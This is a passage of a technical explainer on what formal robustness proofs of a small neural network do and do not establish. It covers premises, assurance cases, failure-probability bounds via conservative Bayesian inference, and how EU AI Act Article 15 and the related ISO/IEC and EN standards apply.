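| The verifier's answer is sound | A proof that a separate program has checked | The tool's maker or a test laboratory |
| The pipeline behaves as the proof assumes | Tests or proofs for the sensors, preprocessing and controller | The company that assembles the system |
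| Use stays inside the domain | Operating limits and monitoring records | The operator |

The conclusion needs all eight premises. If an assessor is 95% confident in each, her 5% doubts can add up to 40%, so her confidence in the conclusion may be as low as 60%. (It would be 66% if the premises were independent.) Removing all doubt about the verifier would raise that minimum only to 65%. The weakest premise is often not the proof, so an assessor who wants more confidence in the conclusion should work on whichever premise she doubts most.

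No single party can supply all the evidence, and some of it doesn't exist when the product ships, because the last premise depends on what the operator does for years afterwards. Under the ISO/IEC draft of Part 3, a re-evaluation must document changes to both the network and the domain. For a network that keeps learning in use, the draft requires assessments on both the earlier and the updated data distribution. A statistical assessment can continue through such updates, but each update requires a new proof.

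### A statement for the example network at ε = 0.14

Suppose the example network monitors a machine, and label A means "keep running" while B means "stop". At the machine's normal setting, the true values of the two inputs are 0.6 and 0.2. With invented product details, an assessor could sign the following statement:

> Verifier V, version 2.1, proved that the network in monitor.onnx (opset 13) gives y of at least 0.02, and therefore label A, for all real x₁ from 0.46 to 0.74 and x₂ from 0.06 to 0.34. A separate checker accepted the proof, and the verification record contains the hashes of the network and query files. The installed program uses 32-bit arithmetic, but rounding changes y by less than 0.000001 on these inputs, so the program also gives label A. The input ranges include every pair of readings that the sensors can return at the machine's normal setting, because the manufacturer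 guarantees an error of at most 0.12 per sensor and the maintenance engineer allows another 0.02 for ageing. The process engineer confirms that the machine should keep running at this setting. This statement applies only while the machine is at its normal setting, both sensors pass their daily check, the readings reach the network unchanged, and nobody alters the network or its program.

The third paragraph refers to the machine's setting because the readings alone do not determine the right answer. The sensors may return (0.46, 0.34) because they are wrong by 0.14 at the normal setting, or because the machine has moved to (0.46, 0.34). If the machine should stop in the second case, the same input needs two different outputs, and no network can give both. The assessor can therefore assert that A is the right output at the normal setting, but not in every state that produces a reading in the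 box.

### Statements that claim too much

Each of these sentences sounds like a summary of the statement above, but needs a premise that the statement lacks.

| Tempting sentence | Missing premise | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| "The network is robust to noise" | A limit on the noise, at every setting | With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 per sensor, about 1% of readings at the normal setting fall outside the box |
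| "It resists adversarial attack" | A limit on what an attacker can change | Someone who can shift each reading by 0.16 can produce (0.44, 0.36), which gets label B |
| "It complies with ISO/IEC 24029-2" | Evidence that the whole assessment met the standard's requirements | The developer may have skipped a requirement that this query does not involve |
| "The machine is safe" | Evidence that the machine stops whenever it should | If it should stop at (0.9, 0.2), the network wrongly answers A |

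The sentence about compliance also has the wrong subject, because the assessment can comply with the standard but the network cannot. ISO/IEC limit Part 2 to the methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods. A developer who follows it may therefore still find a counterexample, and a proof can be valid even if the developer ignored the standard. An assessor who has checked only the stability criterion could write that the assessment meets the requirements of subclause 5.3.2. A claim about the whole standard would also have to address clause 7, which covers the stages from design to monitoring in operation.

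The word "safe" goes furthest beyond the proof. The proof shows that the machine will not stop needlessly at one setting, which mainly concerns availability. The dangerous error is to keep running during a fault, but the query includes no state in which the machine should stop.

### When the verifier finds a counterexample or gives up

The counterexample (0.44, 0.36) shows that the property is false at ε = 0.16, though the statement at ε = 0.14 remains true. The assessor can't conclude that failures are common, since the failing inputs fill only 1/512 of the square. She also can't conclude that the machine will stop needlessly, because the sensors would have to be wrong by 0.16, which the manufacturer rules out.

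"Unknown" supports only the statement that the verifier, with these settings and this time limit, neither proved nor refuted the property. The run may still have proved something weaker. Interval arithmetic can't prove the label at ε = 0.14, but it does prove that y never falls below −0.06. If the machine's controller stops only when y is below −0.1, that bound is enough to rule out a stop. The same tool also proves label A at 0.12, so an assessor could sign off on the label for new sensors, leaving out the allowance for ageing.

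Unknown verdicts also affect totals. If a verifier proves the property for 80 samples, refutes it for 5 and returns unknown for 15, the property holds for between 80 and 95 of the 100. A supplier who drops the unknowns and reports 80 out of 85, or 94%, is assuming that the property holds as often among the unknown samples as among the decided ones.

### A narrow certainty and a broad word

No amount of sampling achieves the same result. ISO/IEC write in the introduction to Part 2 that statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness, "but proving it requires some form of formal analysis". The assessor can also use a proof to see where doubts remain. If the machine misbehaves at its normal setting, one of the listed premises must be false, and each premise has an owner who can investigate it.

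Ullrich and colleagues doubt that formal statements are the right goal for complex AI systems. They argue that because developers use such systems for tasks whose rules nobody can write down, a general, formal, closed-form solution "appears contradictory". This is a strong objection to a proof that a whole driving system is safe, but a weaker one to the statement about the machine, whose domain consists of two ranges of numbers.

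The word "verified" can also mislead, because a buyer who reads "verified neural network" on a data sheet may reasonably take it to mean that the network works. The digit network in the section on perturbation sizes was correctly proved to give labels that people rejected. This doesn't make the proofs less valuable, but it is a good reason not to call a network "verified". An assessor can instead write "verified that the label is A for these readings", which is longer but much harder to misread.

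### Claims, evidence and doubts in an assurance case

Safety engineers organise arguments of this kind in an assurance case, which is called a safety case if the main claim is about safety. Zhao and colleagues define a safety case as a comprehensive, defensible and valid justification that a system is safe for a given application in a defined operating environment. ISO/IEC 15026-2 sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of an assurance case, according to AI Standards Hub's *Strategies and roadmaps*.

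In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw these cases, the main claim is at the top. An argument strategy divides it into smaller claims until each has direct evidence, and the diagram also records context and assumptions. A claim can refer to another part of the case, which helps when different companies supply the evidence. For the machine, the top claim would be that it keeps running at its normal setting. The eight premises would be the claims below it, and the proof would support only one part of the argument.

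The assessor should also record what could defeat each claim, either by showing that it is false or by only removing the reason to believe it.

| Doubt | Effect on the case | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows a stop at the normal setting | Contradicts the main claim | Find which premise failed |
| A service report shows a sensor error of 0.15 | Contradicts the premise about sensor errors | Replace the sensor, or find a radius that both covers the error and has a proof |
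| The verifier's maker announces a soundness bug | Removes support for the proof, though the property may still be true | Check the saved proof with an unaffected program |

The company cannot resolve the second doubt by proving the property at a larger radius, because the property already fails at 0.15. The company would have to change the sensor or retrain the network.

Zhao and colleagues propose a safety case whose top claim is that the network is sufficiently safe. They divide this claim into one about reliability, which they develop in detail, and one about other properties such as robustness and interpretability, which they discuss more briefly. The proofs of local robustness contribute to the reliability claim.

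### From proofs to a failure probability

The failure probability that Zhao and colleagues use, mentioned in the section on certified accuracy, is called the probability of failure on demand (pfd). If Op(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, then

pfd = the sum of Op(x) over all inputs x that the network labels wrongly

An assessor can derive an upper limit on the pfd from a proof if they know how often inputs fall inside the proved region and that the proved label is correct there. At the machine's normal setting, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, about 99% of readings lie in the box. The pfd at that setting is therefore at most about 1%, even if the network is wrong on every reading outside the box. A limit of 10⁻⁴ would require a standard deviation of about 0.034 or less and noise that is still Gaussian about four standard deviations from the mean, which few manufacturers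 can demonstrate.

For networks whose proofs cover too little of the domain, Zhao and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference*. In ordinary Bayesian analysis, the assessor describes her initial beliefs about the probability of failure on demand (pfd) with a complete probability distribution, then updates it with test results. Zhao and colleagues warn that a conventional initial distribution, such as one that treats all values as equally likely, adds assumptions she can't justify and can make the result dangerously optimistic. In the conservative version, she states only a partial belief about the pfd.

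Suppose her confidence that the pfd is at most a is θ, she needs it to be at most a larger number b, and the network then handles n demands without failure. The least favourable distribution consistent with her belief puts probability θ at a and the rest just above b, where a bad network is most likely to pass the tests. Her confidence that the pfd is at most b becomes

θ(1 − a)ⁿ / (θ(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ)

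With a = 10⁻⁵ and b = 10⁻⁴, this gives:

| Initial confidence θ | After 10,000 demands | After 30,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 94% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.3% |

In the final figure, 10⁻⁴ is the limit on the network's probability of failure on demand (pfd), and 99.3% is the assessor's confidence that the pfd is within that limit. If a and b were equal, her confidence would stay at θ no matter how many demands the network handled, because the tests couldn't distinguish a pfd at the limit from one just above it.

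In their own numerical example, Zhao and colleagues instead predict the chance that the network will handle a given number of future demands without failure. The assessor starts with some confidence that the pfd is no worse than a bound such as 10⁻⁴. The predicted chance is higher if she starts with more confidence or if the network has already handled more demands relative to the number ahead.

Like certified accuracy, the method assumes that inputs are independent and conditions don't change. Zhao and colleagues regard changes in the mix of inputs as a major challenge. They report a belief that dependence between inputs has a negligible effect when failures are absent or rare, but ask for further study. An assessor should be more cautious with camera images, since 30,000 frames at 30 frames a second are less than 17 minutes of video.

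The initial confidence θ is harder to defend because it rests partly on someone's judgement of how much confidence the robustness proofs deserve. The table shows how much that judgement matters.

A backup system can reduce the reliability required of each network, but the same difficult images may cause both channels to fail, so an assessor can't multiply their failure rates to get the system's failure rate. Zhao and colleagues describe dividing a reliability target between such channels as an open challenge.

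### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life cycle. The article sets no perturbation radius and doesn't require formal proofs. It treats adversarial examples, inputs that attackers design to cause errors, as a matter of cybersecurity. A stability proof can therefore serve as evidence of robustness if its perturbation set represents sensor errors, or of cybersecurity if the set represents an attacker's changes.

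Someone still has to translate "appropriate" into a technical requirement. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, try to connect the legal terms with machine-learning research. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a robustness claim has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable, which perturbations the system must withstand, and where it operates. It finds that the planned European standards are still too general to provide this detail, and proposes several layers of standards that account for the use case, the data and the model.

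Companies usually rely on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, to show that a product meets EU law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, once the Official Journal of the EU contains a reference to a harmonised standard, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The authorities then have to disprove conformity. The presumption can also rest on parts of a standard, as the Commission notes in its standardisation request, and an annex shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements.

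Publishing a standard is not enough to create a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC announced on 31 July 2026 that EN 18286, on quality management, was the first published standard in support of the Act. The Commission announced its reference in the Official Journal on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), dated 2 December, describes it as the first harmonised standard for the Act and says it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, not Article 15.

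| Document | Subject | Latest recorded status | Presumption for Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since October 2026 | No, Article 17 only |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Separate project since 4 August 2026 | No |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, including adversarial examples | Under enquiry since May 2026 | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 | Formal methods for robustness | Published International Standard | No |

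An assessor relying on older documents could consult the wrong draft, because robustness used to share Part 2 of the 18229 series with accuracy. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists Part 2 as "Transparency", but a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, still refers to it as the draft on accuracy and robustness. The guide offers practical but not legally binding recommendations for use until harmonised standards are available. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the start date of the robustness project, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027 for the cybersecurity draft.

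ISO/IEC 24029-2 could become a European standard through the agreement between ISO and CEN. Genorma's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* lists a project to adopt it without changes, but the last step it records is from January 2023. AI Standards Hub's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* lists the British edition as "BS ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023", without the letters "EN" that mark a European standard. Adoption alone would not give the standard a presumption of conformity with Article 15 of the Act, because the Commission would first have to assess it against the Act and publish the reference. The Commission prefers to build on international standards but requests new ones where the international ones don't match the law, as it did for quality management even though ISO/IEC 42001 existed. By early December 2026, neither ISO/IEC 24029-2 nor a European standard based on it had a recorded presumption of conformity.

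The legal deadlines will apply even if the standards are not ready. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. A lift manufacturer that used the example network as a safety component could include the statement at ε = 0.14 in its technical documentation. Without a harmonised standard, it would have to persuade the assessor that 0.14 is an appropriate radius, and it would need separate evidence that the lift stops when it should.
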